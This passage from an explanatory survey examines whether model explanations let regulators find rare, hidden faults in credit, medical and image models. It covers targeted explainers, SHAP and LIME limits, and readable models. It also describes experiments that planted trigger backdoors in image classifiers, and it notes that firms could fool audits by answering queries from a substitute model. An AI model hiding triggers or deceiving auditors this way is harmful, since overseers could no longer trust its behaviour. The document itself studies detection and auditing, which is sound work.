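| Share of the disagreement between the two models | 0% | 100% |

The variance of a yes-or-no variable with frequency p is p(1 − p). That gives 0.25 for past defaults and 0.0099 for credit lines, so past defaults account for about 96% of the total. An agnostic explainer with room for one variable therefore includes past defaults. The regulator sees that its weight is £1,000 and agrees with it. The summary also shows the average prediction, which is £100 lower than the regulator wants, so the regulator makes the lender add £100 to every predicted loss. The average is now correct, but the prediction for each borrower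 with a credit line is still £9,900 too low.

A targeted explainer includes credit lines instead. The regulator can then see that the lender's model adds only £1,000 for them and requires £11,000. Seeing this removes the whole disagreement.

The agnostic explainer is working correctly here, since it fits the lender's model better than any other one-variable summary. It would include credit lines only if they added more than five times as much to the predicted loss as past defaults do. If only one applicant in a million had a credit line, they would have to add more than 500 times as much.

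The regulator could also ban complex models and require a simple one that it can read in full. Theorem 1 shows that, for the same kind of disagreement, allowing the complex model is better for the regulator when the summary leaves less of L(x) − R(x) unexplained than the simple model leaves of R(x). In the example, with losses in thousands of pounds, the regulator's average squared error is 0 for the complex model with a targeted explainer and 0.99 with an agnostic one. A simple model based only on credit lines would have an error of 0.25, so a regulator who relied on the agnostic summary would have done better to ban the complex model.

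### The credit-card study

Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on the records of about 300,000 Americans who opened a credit card in 2012. Each record had 518 variables, such as late payments and credit limits. The researchers trained models on 80% of the records to predict who would default within two years, and tested them on the rest. The complex models were boosted trees, which add together the outputs of many small decision trees. Each summary had five variables. Because there are about 300 billion ways to choose five variables from 518, the researchers used LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, to find a good set.

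The researchers studied two disagreements between the regulator and the lender. In the fairness case, the regulator wants smaller differences in predicted repayment between ethnic minorities and other applicants. The researchers inferred ethnicity from names and addresses. In the downturn case, the regulator cares only about accuracy in a bad economy, while the lender gives the bad economy a weight of 20%. The researchers assumed the lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 85%.

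| Model | Fairness case: approval gap, in percentage points | Fairness case: squared error | Downturn case: squared error in the downturn | Downturn case: squared error in good times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender, no constraint | 4.55 | 0.0934 | 0.1778 | 0.0932 |
| Lender, agnostic explainer | 0.87 | 0.1025 | 0.1564 | 0.1231 |
| Lender, targeted explainer | 0.04 | 0.1031 | 0.1555 | 0.1246 |
| Regulator's choice of complex model | −2.33 | 0.1077 | 0.1513 | 0.1305 |
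| Regulator's choice of five-variable model | 1.00 | 0.1142 | 0.1752 | 0.1333 |

In the fairness case, the targeted explainer almost closed the approval gap and lost only slightly more accuracy than the agnostic one. (The negative figure means the regulator's own model would approve minority applicants more often.) The two summaries differed because the variables that best predict default are not the ones that best distinguish the groups. The agnostic explainer relied on records of missed payments, while the targeted one added average credit limits and whether people pay off their cards in full, which Blattner and colleagues link to past exclusion from credit.

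The 0.04-point gap depends on the 85% cut-off. The gap in average predicted repayment fell much less, from 10.1 points with no constraint to 4.6 with the agnostic explainer and 4.0 with the targeted one. A lender with a different cut-off might therefore have a larger approval gap. But targeting also did better in an earlier experiment, which Blattner and colleagues reported in slides from November 2021. That experiment used a different kind of model, a neural network with 50 input variables, and ten-variable summaries. The gap between groups, measured in log-odds, fell from 0.935 to 0.535 with the agnostic explainer and to 0.457 with the targeted one, compared with 0.450 for the regulator's own choice.

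Targeting added little in the downturn case, which is closer to a safety regulator's concerns. The agnostic explainer achieved 81% of the reduction in squared error that the regulator's own model would have brought, and the targeted explainer 84%. Blattner and colleagues explain that both summaries drew on similar records of credit trouble, because the people most at risk in the simulated downturn looked much like those most likely to default anyway. A general summary misses a danger only when it depends on factors that matter little to the model's ordinary predictions.

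The effect on actual lending was smaller still. Among people who would default in the downturn, the unconstrained lender approved 64.8%, the lender with the targeted explainer approved 63.5%, and the regulator's own model would have approved 62.1%. At that cut-off, even giving the regulator complete control over the model would have prevented few bad loans. The constraint also raised the lender's squared error in good times by about a third. Both parties still did better than under the five-variable model the regulator would have imposed, which had larger errors in good times and bad.

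### Limits of the theory for rare failures

Blattner and colleagues simulated the recession in these results by adding another 50,000 people whose card applications lenders had recently rejected. They assumed that all of these people would repay in good times and default in bad times. The group makes up about one in seven of the combined records, so it is not rare. A regulator can learn from the study how much the choice of summary matters when a disagreement affects many borrowers, but the study did not include a one-in-a-million failure.

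A more basic problem is that the regulator must already know where the danger lies. To build the targeted explainers, the researchers needed a label for the people the parties disagreed about, which was ethnicity in one case and membership of the rejected group in the other. A regulator who suspects that falling house prices would hurt borrowers with credit lines can ask how the model treats credit lines, but without that suspicion the regulator has no R(x) to subtract. Targeting is therefore much better suited to finding known illegal practices than unknown dangers.

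Blattner and colleagues would answer that nobody can explain a model well without deciding what the explanation is for. Even an agnostic explainer reflects a decision that common behaviour matters most. Blattner and colleagues also allow the regulator some ignorance. When it chooses the variables, it needs only a range of possible disagreements and a probability for each, and Theorem 2 averages over them. This helps if the regulator is unsure how badly a crash would hurt certain borrowers, but not if it left the crash out of the range.

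Even a targeted explainer can leave out a rare danger, because the formula in Theorem 2 still averages over applicants. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 has a home-equity credit line, and the parties disagree by £10,000 about credit lines and by £1,000 about past defaults. The disagreement over past defaults adds 0.25 to the average squared difference, while the one over credit lines adds only 0.10, so a targeted explainer with room for one variable would show past defaults. A regulator concerned with the worst case would want to minimise the largest disagreement instead of the average one. For some readable models, a program can calculate that largest disagreement exactly.

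The second part of Theorem 1 seems more reassuring. It covers parties who want the same prediction for any given person but care about different populations. For example, a company might build a screening algorithm to be accurate across all its customers' patients, while one hospital cares only about its own patients, who are older. Blattner and colleagues prove that no conflict arises if the company can use a model of any complexity. Such a model can give the best possible prediction for every type of patient, so it is also the best model for the hospital. A simple model would have to give up accuracy for some patients to gain it for others, so a rule requiring simplicity would create a conflict.

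The theorem implies that a regulator who cares most about rare types of borrower could leave the lender alone, provided that every type the regulator cares about also occurs in the lender's population. It also assumes that the lender has enough data to find the best prediction for each type. Blattner and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and note that, with limited data, the weight the lender gives to each group may matter.

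Data on rare groups are always limited. The credit-card models were trained on about 240,000 records. A type of borrower that makes up one in 10,000 would appear in them about 24 times. If 15% of such borrowers default, a default rate estimated from those 24 would typically be wrong by about seven percentage points. A type that makes up one in a million would probably not appear at all. The model's predictions for that type would then be based on data from other borrowers, and a lender who wants low average error would have little reason to improve them.

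### Audits of outcomes and of training

A regulator that can't say in advance what it fears could wait and judge the results, for instance by fining banks for excessive defaults without needing to know which variable caused them. Blattner and colleagues consider this as an extension of their theory and see two main problems. The results often arrive late, and they depend on luck as well as the lender's choices. A lender with a sound model can lose heavily in a recession, so punishing every loss makes lenders too cautious. Their slides add that limited liability means a firm can lose no more than it owns, so a large fine may not deter it from risking a disaster.

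They recommend both checking the model's explanation before the model is used and penalising bad outcomes afterwards. The penalties would be less effective for rare failures. If a lender's model fails only in a crash that has a 2% chance of happening each year, the lender has about an 82% chance of passing ten annual audits in a row.

The theory covers only the finished model's predictions. Blattner and colleagues suggest another extension, in which regulators could also examine the lender's training data and training procedure. This could expose some rare dangers that no summary of predictions would show. For example, if all the training data come from years of rising house prices, a regulator can see that the lender has no evidence about a crash, whatever the model predicts.

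Two of the three economists later wrote *Regulating Algorithms* with a legal scholar (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024). They divide regulation into three stages: before training, between training and use, and after use begins. They argue that rules fixed before training are rigid and rules about outcomes are blunt, but that algorithms offer an unusual opportunity in the middle stage. A bank can't list every decision a new loan officer will make, but it can test a finished model on any applicant, real or invented, before using it.

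### Must every simpler explanation be wrong somewhere?

A five-variable summary is very short, so it is natural to ask whether a longer or cleverer one could capture everything. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that it could not, unless it were about as complex as the model. The proof measures complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the same output for every input, which mathematicians call Kolmogorov complexity and write as K. Let f be the model and g an explanation that also gives an output for every input. The theorem is:

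If K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x,

where c is a constant that depends on the programming language. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that g agreed with f on every input. The shortest program for g would then also compute f, so K(f) could be no larger than K(g). But g was supposed to be simpler than f, which is a contradiction.

Suppose a bank's model applies a one-line rule to ten million accounts, except that it always approves 1,000 accounts whose numbers follow no pattern. Any program that reproduces the model has to contain those numbers in some form, so a much shorter program must get at least one account wrong. An explanation that gives only the one-line rule would still agree with the model on at least 99.99% of accounts.

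The theorem concerns what a model computes, not how large its file is. A network with a billion weights might compute something that a short program could reproduce, and then a short, perfect explanation would exist. Regulators can't check in general whether a model has such an explanation, because no method can calculate K for every function.

The theorem also guarantees very little about the size of the error. Rao shows that the largest error must be at least as big as the smallest possible change in the model's output. For a model that only approves or refuses, that means a complete reversal, where the explanation indicates refusal for somebody the model approves. But if the output is a continuous score, the smallest possible change can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the theorem does not rule out a negligible error.

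This weakens the paper's main policy conclusion. Rao argues that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. The proof relies on the same guarantee, and assumes that the guaranteed error exceeds any threshold for "negligible" once a model is complex enough. But the smallest possible change to an output does not grow as a model becomes more complex. The conclusion holds for a regulator who counts any wrong decision as serious, but the proof does not establish it for one who tolerates small errors in a score.

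Whether the disagreement matters in practice depends on which inputs it affects, and the theorem does not identify them. *The Explainability Trilemma*, an essay about Rao's work in the newsletter Burden of Proof, describes a model that classifies scans of the retina. A simple explanation of this model might be wrong only for combinations of measurements that no eye could produce, in which case doctors could ignore the disagreement.

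Rao supports this hope with a result about average error. An explanation that has to match the model only on the inputs it normally receives can be far simpler than one that has to match everywhere. Real data tend to follow patterns. If a model takes 1,000 measurements but real cases vary in only about ten independent ways, the length of an accurate explanation depends on the ten and not on the 1,000. In some cases the average error can even be zero, because the explanation and the model differ only on inputs that never occur. (Rao states that a simpler explanation must always have some average error, but that cannot be right in such cases.)

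This result has a drawback for detecting rare failures, because the explanation becomes simpler by ignoring inputs that break the usual pattern. *The Explainability Trilemma* warns that an explanation can become misleading when a hospital starts to see different patients or buys a new scanner, or when somebody deliberately submits an input on which the explanation is wrong. It proposes that developers record the range of inputs for which they claim an explanation is faithful, and watch for cases outside it. Such monitoring could detect a new scanner, which changes thousands of images. It would be much less likely to catch a saboteur with one of the 1,000 account numbers, because that application would look like any other.

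Rao's theorem limits explanations that try to reproduce a model's outputs, but a short statement can still be true of the model at every input. "The model always approves the accounts on a stored list" is accurate and would alert a regulator, although nobody could use it to predict which accounts the model will approve. Rao also proposes that regulators set requirements for a particular purpose by naming the inputs that matter, the error they will tolerate and the kind of explanation they will accept. This is close to a targeted explainer, and it too requires somebody to decide beforehand which inputs matter.

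## Do explanations of single decisions expose hidden faults?

A regulator can use feature attributions and counterfactuals to examine why a model made a particular decision, instead of asking for one summary of the whole model. These methods have exposed real faults in image classifiers, including medical ones, but those faults affected many inputs. In experiments with deliberately planted faults, explanations usually helped people find a fault only if they already knew what to look for.

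### How SHAP and LIME treat a rare fault

SHAP scores each variable by the average change in the model's prediction when that variable is added to different combinations of the others. To work out the prediction without a variable, SHAP fills in values from a baseline, usually a sample of the training data, and averages the model's outputs.

Suppose that a credit model predicts a 40% risk of default for applicants who have missed payments and 20% for everyone else, and that half of applicants have missed payments. The model also has a fault. One applicant in a million has a particular account code, for which the model always predicts a risk of zero. An auditor uses SHAP to explain the predictions for two applicants who have both missed payments:

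| | Applicant with an ordinary code | Applicant with the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction for the baseline | 30% | 30% |
| Prediction given missed payments only | 40% | 40% |
| Prediction given account code only | 30% | 0% |
| Prediction given both | 40% | 0% |
| Share of missed payments | +10 points | +5 points |
| Share of account code | 0 points | −35 points |

The explanation for the applicant with the faulty code identifies the fault. For the other applicant, the account code's exact share is about 0.00004 points, which any report would round to zero. The software would probably return exactly zero, because it uses a small baseline to save time. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) used 100 baseline records in its SHAP experiments. A random set of 100 records has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing the faulty code.

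LIME has the same limitation because it relies on randomly altered copies of one input. Bilodeau and colleagues used 100 copies for each input. If none of those copies contains the faulty code, LIME's weighted sum can't reflect the fault.

An explanation of a single decision covers only that decision, so auditors who never sample the dangerous input never see its explanation. If they do sample it, they can detect the failure from the prediction alone, for example when the model predicts no risk for somebody who misses payments. The explanation then helps them find the cause.

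### What an auditor can conclude from an attribution

Even for ordinary inputs, an attribution supports fewer conclusions than it seems to. Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether someone who sees only the attribution can tell how the model would respond to a change in one variable. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if the shares add up to the gap between this prediction and the average prediction for the baseline:

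sum of shares = f(x) − E[f(X)],

where x is the input and E is the average over baseline inputs X. A method is linear if, whenever a model simply adds up separate functions of each variable, a variable's share depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks.

Suppose a bank predicts default from income alone. It predicts a 20% risk for an applicant who earns £40,000, and the average prediction is also 20%. Completeness requires the variables' shares to add up to the difference between those two predictions, so income's share is zero. The share is zero whether the predicted risk is flat around £40,000 or falls steeply with every extra pound, so an auditor who reads it as "income does not matter here" could be badly wrong.

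The theorem extends this to models with many variables. An auditor wants to separate models that have some behaviour, such as reacting to a watermark on an X-ray, from models that don't. Sensitivity is the chance of flagging a model that has the behaviour, and specificity is the chance of clearing one that lacks it. Both refer to whichever model is hardest to judge. For any test based only on a complete and linear attribution,

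specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin reaches this limit, with 50% for each. To prove the theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near x and any share, some model has both. They keep the model fixed near x and change it elsewhere until the average over the baseline produces the share they want. This requires a flexible family of models, such as ordinary neural networks.

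Because the hardest case, a model trained to defeat an attribution method, may never occur in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained networks on five tabular datasets, one of them about credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks and examined 20 inputs. They checked whether attributions could reveal which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients, which measure the model's slope at the input, did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The results suggest that the problem also occurs outside contrived examples, though they may not carry over to a large commercial model because the networks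 were small.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach, which is to change the feature many times and see what the model does. Suppose that the auditor varies one feature by up to δ and wants to detect a change in output of at least ε. Let L be the fastest rate at which the output can change. After n queries, the chance of detecting the change is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n,

and the auditor never wrongly accuses a model that ignores the feature. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give a 92% chance. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that the auditor varies together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at about 20,000 queries for a chance above 90%.

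Direct queries are more reliable than attributions here, but finding a rare fault can still take many queries. A fault that appears only in a very narrow range of values makes the output change abruptly, so L is large. Increasing L from 1 to 1,000 would increase the number of queries the auditor needs for a single feature from five to more than 6,000.

### Experiments with planted faults

Researchers can plant faults and then measure whether explanations help people find them. The best-known experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used image classifiers.

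Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs using images that showed every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds, and it sorted pictures of empty sky and empty forest with 97% accuracy. The researchers then applied 15 attribution methods, including SHAP and LIME, and found that the methods gave weight to the background.

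People made less use of this evidence than one might expect. In a related study, 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells models to identify dog breeds. They saw predictions and heat maps, which colour the most influential pixels, and rated each model from 1 (definitely do not sell) to 5 (definitely sell). Depending on the attribution method, the median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound model and 2 or 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Some participants still recommended the faulty model. They rejected models with other faults much more firmly, such as a network whose top layer the researchers had reset to random values. However, they did so mainly because those models gave wrong answers, and a model with a rare fault gives almost no wrong answers on the inputs a tester sees.

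Several heat-map methods produced nearly the same picture after a reset erased what the network's upper layers had learned. A sensible-looking heat map from one of these methods is therefore weak evidence that the model is sound.

Participants in such studies usually know roughly what kind of fault to expect, but regulators often do not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this difference in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In one experiment, they added a hospital's tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that a network learned to estimate age from the tag. They also planted a striped pattern and a blurred background.

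When an X-ray contained the tag, the attribution methods highlighted it. They also tended to highlight it for sound models that ignored it, so a highlighted tag could be a false alarm. For X-rays without the tag, the researchers compared heat maps from the faulty model and a sound one, and concluded that the differences would not alert anyone to the fault. That conclusion depends on how much difference counts as a warning. On the hand X-rays, three of the four methods gave similarity scores between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity by the researchers' own rule of thumb. No method reliably revealed the blur, even in X-rays that contained it.

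The researchers also asked 200 people to rate models from 1 to 5 for deployment. They warned half of the participants about possible false signals. The median ratings were:

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

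A concept test measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user names, such as "hospital tag". Concept tests led participants to reject the faulty model only when the researchers had warned them. Without a warning, heat maps and concept tests raised some doubt, lowering the median rating from 4 to 3, but participants still did not reject the model.

Part of the difficulty may lie with the people reading the explanations. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced them with a program. For each planted fault, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks to classify simple shapes, then trained the program to tell the two groups apart from their explanations alone. They tested it on networks not used in its training. Even for images that had no planted mark and came from an unaffected class, the program was right 59% to 69%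 of the time with heat maps and 71% to 86% with influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing.

Explanations of ordinary inputs can therefore contain traces of a fault that those inputs do not trigger, although people rarely notice the traces. But to train the program, Cardozo and colleagues needed many networks with the same fault, and a regulator who could build those networks would already know what the fault was.

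Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, came closest to the problem of a hidden trigger. They planted 12 triggers in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. One, a smiley-face sticker, made the network identify pictures as a bullfrog 95.8% of the time. They planted each sticker or visual style by altering only one training image in 3,000. The network's accuracy on clean pictures fell by 2.9 percentage points, so an ordinary test would have shown a slightly less accurate model without revealing the triggers.

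The researchers gave 16 attribution tools a large advantage by applying them to pictures that already contained the trigger, a sticker. Most of the tools still did not reliably locate it better than a simple program that traces the edges of objects. The researchers then tested nine methods of feature synthesis, which build or search for an image feature that pushes the network towards a chosen output. These methods don't need an example of the trigger, so they could in principle find one that no tester has seen.

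One hundred people judged the results of each synthesis method by picking the true trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best methods did much better, but none led people to the right answer more than half the time on average. None worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole picture. Combining all nine methods gave the best average result, though the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

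A real investigation would be harder because investigators would not be given a list of eight candidates or the category that the trigger produces. Casper and colleagues add that networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly, which probably makes them easier to find than natural faults. However, 12 triggers are a small sample, and the researchers caution against dismissing a tool because it failed one test.

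More recent evidence is more encouraging for common faults. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a system that looks for recurring patterns in the explanations of many recordings. Its developers planted five misleading sounds in training data, and their classifiers came to rely on four of them. The system described three of the four clearly but described the other, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for models that had not learned a shortcut. This improves on the 2022 experiments because nobody had to guess the fault in advance, but a method that looks for recurring patterns is poorly suited to a fault that appears once in a million recordings.

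Imbalanced data cause similar trouble for images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) examined a tool that sorts heat maps into groups to reveal a network's different strategies. The tool worked less well when the relevant features were complex or when one group of images was very small.

### Were the faults rare or merely unnoticed?

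Explanations have also exposed faults outside such experiments, and Delzer and Bender recount several cases. One network recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture, and another identified wolves by the snow behind them. A network that diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays relied on markers that differed between hospitals, and others predicted cancer from the way a laboratory had stained its samples. In a 2020 paper cited by Adebayo and colleagues, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported a similar problem in networks that diagnosed COVID-19 from X-rays.

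These faults were not rare. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of X-rays, and 90% of patients at one have pneumonia, compared with 10% at the other. A network that uses only the hospital marker will be right 90% of the time, including on test X-rays from the same two hospitals. But the fault affects every prediction, so an auditor checking ten random heat maps could expect to see the marker highlighted in most of them.

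The failures, by contrast, could go undetected in any number of tests on X-rays from the original hospitals, even if the same network did no better than guessing at a third hospital with different markers. In this respect the medical cases are a strong argument for explanations, because an explanation can reveal the danger before anyone tries the network elsewhere. Explanations work here because the faulty rule is active on the inputs already available, whereas a planted trigger or the faulty account code has almost no effect on the available inputs.

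Explanations can also help repair such faults. Delzer and Bender compared several ways of correcting networks that rely on shortcuts, using small and heavily skewed sets of images. Explanation-based methods generally did better than the others. The most consistent method generates counterfactual images, in which a small change flips the network's answer, and uses them as extra training examples. But when the tests contained very few images without the shortcut, the researchers could not reliably tell which corrected network was best. Someone who repairs a rare fault may therefore have no dependable way to check the repair.

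### When an explanation saves queries

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies mathematically how much an explanation could help an auditor who used it perfectly, whereas the experiments show how explanations perform in practice. The auditor wants to know whether a firm's model is sensitive to one chosen feature, such as an applicant's sex. To find out, the auditor sends inputs to the firm and receives the model's decision on each, with an explanation.

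Yadav and colleagues call two applications a "responsive" pair if they differ only in that feature and the model treats them differently. The model is sensitive to the feature if any responsive pair exists, however rare. Without explanations, the auditor can test pairs at random. If one pair in a million is responsive, the auditor must test about three million pairs to have a 95% chance of finding one, by the rule of three.

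For a linear classifier, one good counterfactual can replace all the others. Such a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and approves anyone whose total exceeds a threshold. Suppose the total is 3 × income score + 4 × savings score + 0 × postcode score, and the threshold is 25. For an applicant who scores zero on income and savings, the nearest point at which the decision changes is an income score of 3 and a savings score of 4, with the postcode score unchanged. The total there is 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25.

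The changes of 3, 4 and 0 match the weights. This always happens, because the shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, and so are the weights. If the counterfactual leaves a feature unchanged, that feature's weight is zero, so no pair of applications can be responsive to it. A single query is enough to establish this for all applicants, including those nobody has tested.

How much an explanation of one decision reveals depends as much on the type of model as on the explanation. A linear classifier uses the same weights for everybody, so what an auditor learns from one applicant applies to all. A neural network's output can depend on postcode for some applicants but not others. For such a model, a counterfactual identifies the smallest change to the input that would flip the decision, so it can miss a hidden trigger that may require a much larger change.

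Anchor explanations help an auditor less. An anchor is a set of conditions under which the model almost always gives the same decision, for example "income above £30,000 and no missed payments". In the worst case, the anchor covers only cases whose decisions the auditor could already have worked out. A linear classifier with a threshold of zero, for instance, decides by the sign of a weighted sum of the features. Doubling every feature doubles the sum but doesn't change its sign, so the decision stays the same. An anchor that covered only scaled copies of the original applicant would be accurate but give the auditor no new information. Yadav and colleagues prove that the auditor may then need about as many queries as without explanations.

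Typical anchors did better in the experiments. Each anchor let the auditor add as many as 30 more examples with known decisions, without asking the firm about them. On a standard set of census records about income, the auditor needed fewer than half as many queries to estimate the model's weights to a given accuracy.

The most important result for rare faults is about decision trees, which reach each decision through a series of yes-or-no questions. The explanation for a decision is the path the model followed. An auditor looking for a particular feature changes one answer on the path to reach a different branch, reads the new path, and repeats this until the feature appears. Yadav and colleagues prove that the number of queries grows at most in proportion to the size of the tree. Because this number does not depend on how many applicants reach a given branch, the method can find a rule that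 random testing would almost never trigger.

In a tree of 1,030 nodes trained on credit-card defaults, the auditor needed an average of 54 queries to discover that the model used the applicant's sex, compared with 905 for random testing. In a tree of 1,158 nodes trained on the census records, the averages were 10 for the auditor and 160 for random testing. These branches were uncommon but far more common than one in a million, so the reduction in queries could be much larger for a truly rare rule.

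The method is still limited as a way to find severe failures. An auditor can use it to learn that a feature affects some decisions, but not how much harm it can do. For instance, a credit model should respond to income, so confirming this reveals little about whether it ever responds disastrously. The auditor also has to choose the feature beforehand and trust the firm's answers.

### Explanations supplied by the audited firm

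Explanations supplied by the firm under audit can misrepresent the model. Huang and Hooker, who study insurance risk and statistics, warn that a pricing model can look fair in a partial dependence plot, a standard chart of how the model's average prediction varies with one feature, while its prices for real customers remain biased. Their research concerns these plots, so it does not by itself show how often SHAP or LIME reports mislead. They advise companies to treat the plots as signals instead of proof, and to examine the model's actual outputs for real groups of customers, such as those in a given age band or location.

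That advice works for finding discrimination, but it works for finding rare failures only if the auditor looks beyond group averages. One absurdly high price in an age band of 10,000 drivers barely changes the band's average, but it stands out in a list of the highest prices. A safety regulator would also need to test artificial inputs, because the real customers may not yet include anyone who triggers the failure.

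Regulators with black-box access to a firm's model could compute explanations themselves instead of relying on the firm. They could choose the inputs and the baseline and run SHAP or LIME. They would then know that the explanation came from the model they had queried, but not that the firm uses the same model for its customers. Yadav and colleagues point out that no series of queries can expose a firm that answers every query from a substitute model. They suggest that the firm hand its model to a trusted third party, who would answer the auditor's questions.

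If the decisions are genuine but the explanations may not be, an auditor can check the explanations by sampling. For an anchor, the auditor draws cases that meet its conditions and counts how often the model gives the stated decision. Estimating that share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 cases, by a standard statistical bound. Searching directly for responsive pairs that make up 1% of the total takes about 300 pairs. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend that an auditor who thinks a firm is likely to lie should ignore anchors and test the model directly. To check a counterfactual, the auditor searches for a smaller change that also flips the decision. Finding one disproves the firm's explanation, but failing to find one doesn't confirm it, and for some kinds of model a conclusive check would take too much computation.

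Cryptography could offer a stronger guarantee while keeping the model secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets a firm show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data behind it. Yadav and colleagues propose using such proofs in their audits, but leave this to future work. In principle, a firm could commit to one fixed model and prove that every decision and explanation came from it, so it could not switch to another model for difficult questions. The regulator would still need proof that customers' decisions came from the same model. Even then, the guarantee would cover only the calculation, and a correctly computed SHAP explanation for an ordinary applicant would still give the faulty account code a share of zero.

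## Are simple, readable models safer in the worst case?

A separate explanation can misrepresent a model, but a readable model avoids this problem because people can read the actual rules it uses. A reader can find dangerous behaviour in those rules even where no test data exist, and for some kinds of readable model a program can calculate the worst case exactly. But readable models can behave just as badly as opaque ones, and somebody still has to recognise the danger.

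### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that neural networks were the most accurate. But a less accurate model made of readable rules, trained on the same data, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

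The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that asthmatics often seek care sooner. The hospitals needed to know who would die without treatment, but the records only showed who died after receiving it. A hospital that followed the model would have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

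Average accuracy could not reveal the danger because the asthmatics in the test data had also received intensive care. Suppose that 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care and 30% die without it. A model that predicts 5% matches the test data, and correcting the prediction to 30% would lower its measured accuracy. The researchers learned of the problem by reading the rule and asking doctors about it, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk on the case.

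The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected it, for instance by retraining without asthmatics, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might need correcting. For example, if pregnant women also received intensive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. They chose logistic regression instead, which gives each patient characteristic a weight and adds up the results. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma rule too, but changing one weight corrected it.

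Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 14,199 patients from one of the original datasets. An additive model computes a separate score for each feature and adds the scores, so an analyst can draw each feature's effect as a graph. Theirs also scored ten pairs of features. It learned the asthma pattern again and also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, possibly for the same reason. The researchers of the 1990s had readable models too, but had not recognised the lung disease or chest pain patterns.

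The graph for heart rate revealed a gap in the data. The records listed a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients, because staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, but the model still assigns a score to a rate of 80. If a new hospital entered actual heart rates, most of its patients would receive heart rate scores that were not based on any data. Tests on the original records could not expose this problem, but anyone can see it by comparing the graph with the data.

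### Rudin's argument against black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that high-stakes decisions call for readable models, not explanations of opaque ones. Like Rao, Rudin points out that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. If the explanations agree with the model 90% of the time, a user can't tell which 10% are wrong.

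Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that many American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs, so if staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. On data from one Florida county, a model with three rules was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. A judge can see that these rules ignore the seriousness of the current crime. Rudin suspects many judges do not know that COMPAS ignores it too.

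Another of her examples, from the California wildfires of 2018, involves rare conditions. Google displayed air-quality ratings from a company's proprietary model, which rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while other measures showed that it was dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. A readable model built from ordinary days might also have failed in wildfire smoke, but outsiders could have found out why. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which also discusses this case, points out that machine learning was developed mainly for low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting, whereas even a single error may be unacceptable in high-stakes decisions.

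However, the usual way of making a model short can itself remove protection against rare failures. The program behind the three-rule model minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a new rule must correct at least 1% of cases to earn its place. A rule that prevents a fatal error for one patient in 10,000 corrects only 0.01%, so the program leaves it out. A doctor can add the rule by hand, but only after noticing that it is missing.

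### Measuring the largest disagreement

Reading a model works only while it is short enough to read. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose that a program should do the searching. It looks for the input on which the model differs most from a reference model that experts already trust. The size of that difference is the maximum deviation:

maximum deviation = the largest value of D(f(x), f₀(x)) over all x in C.

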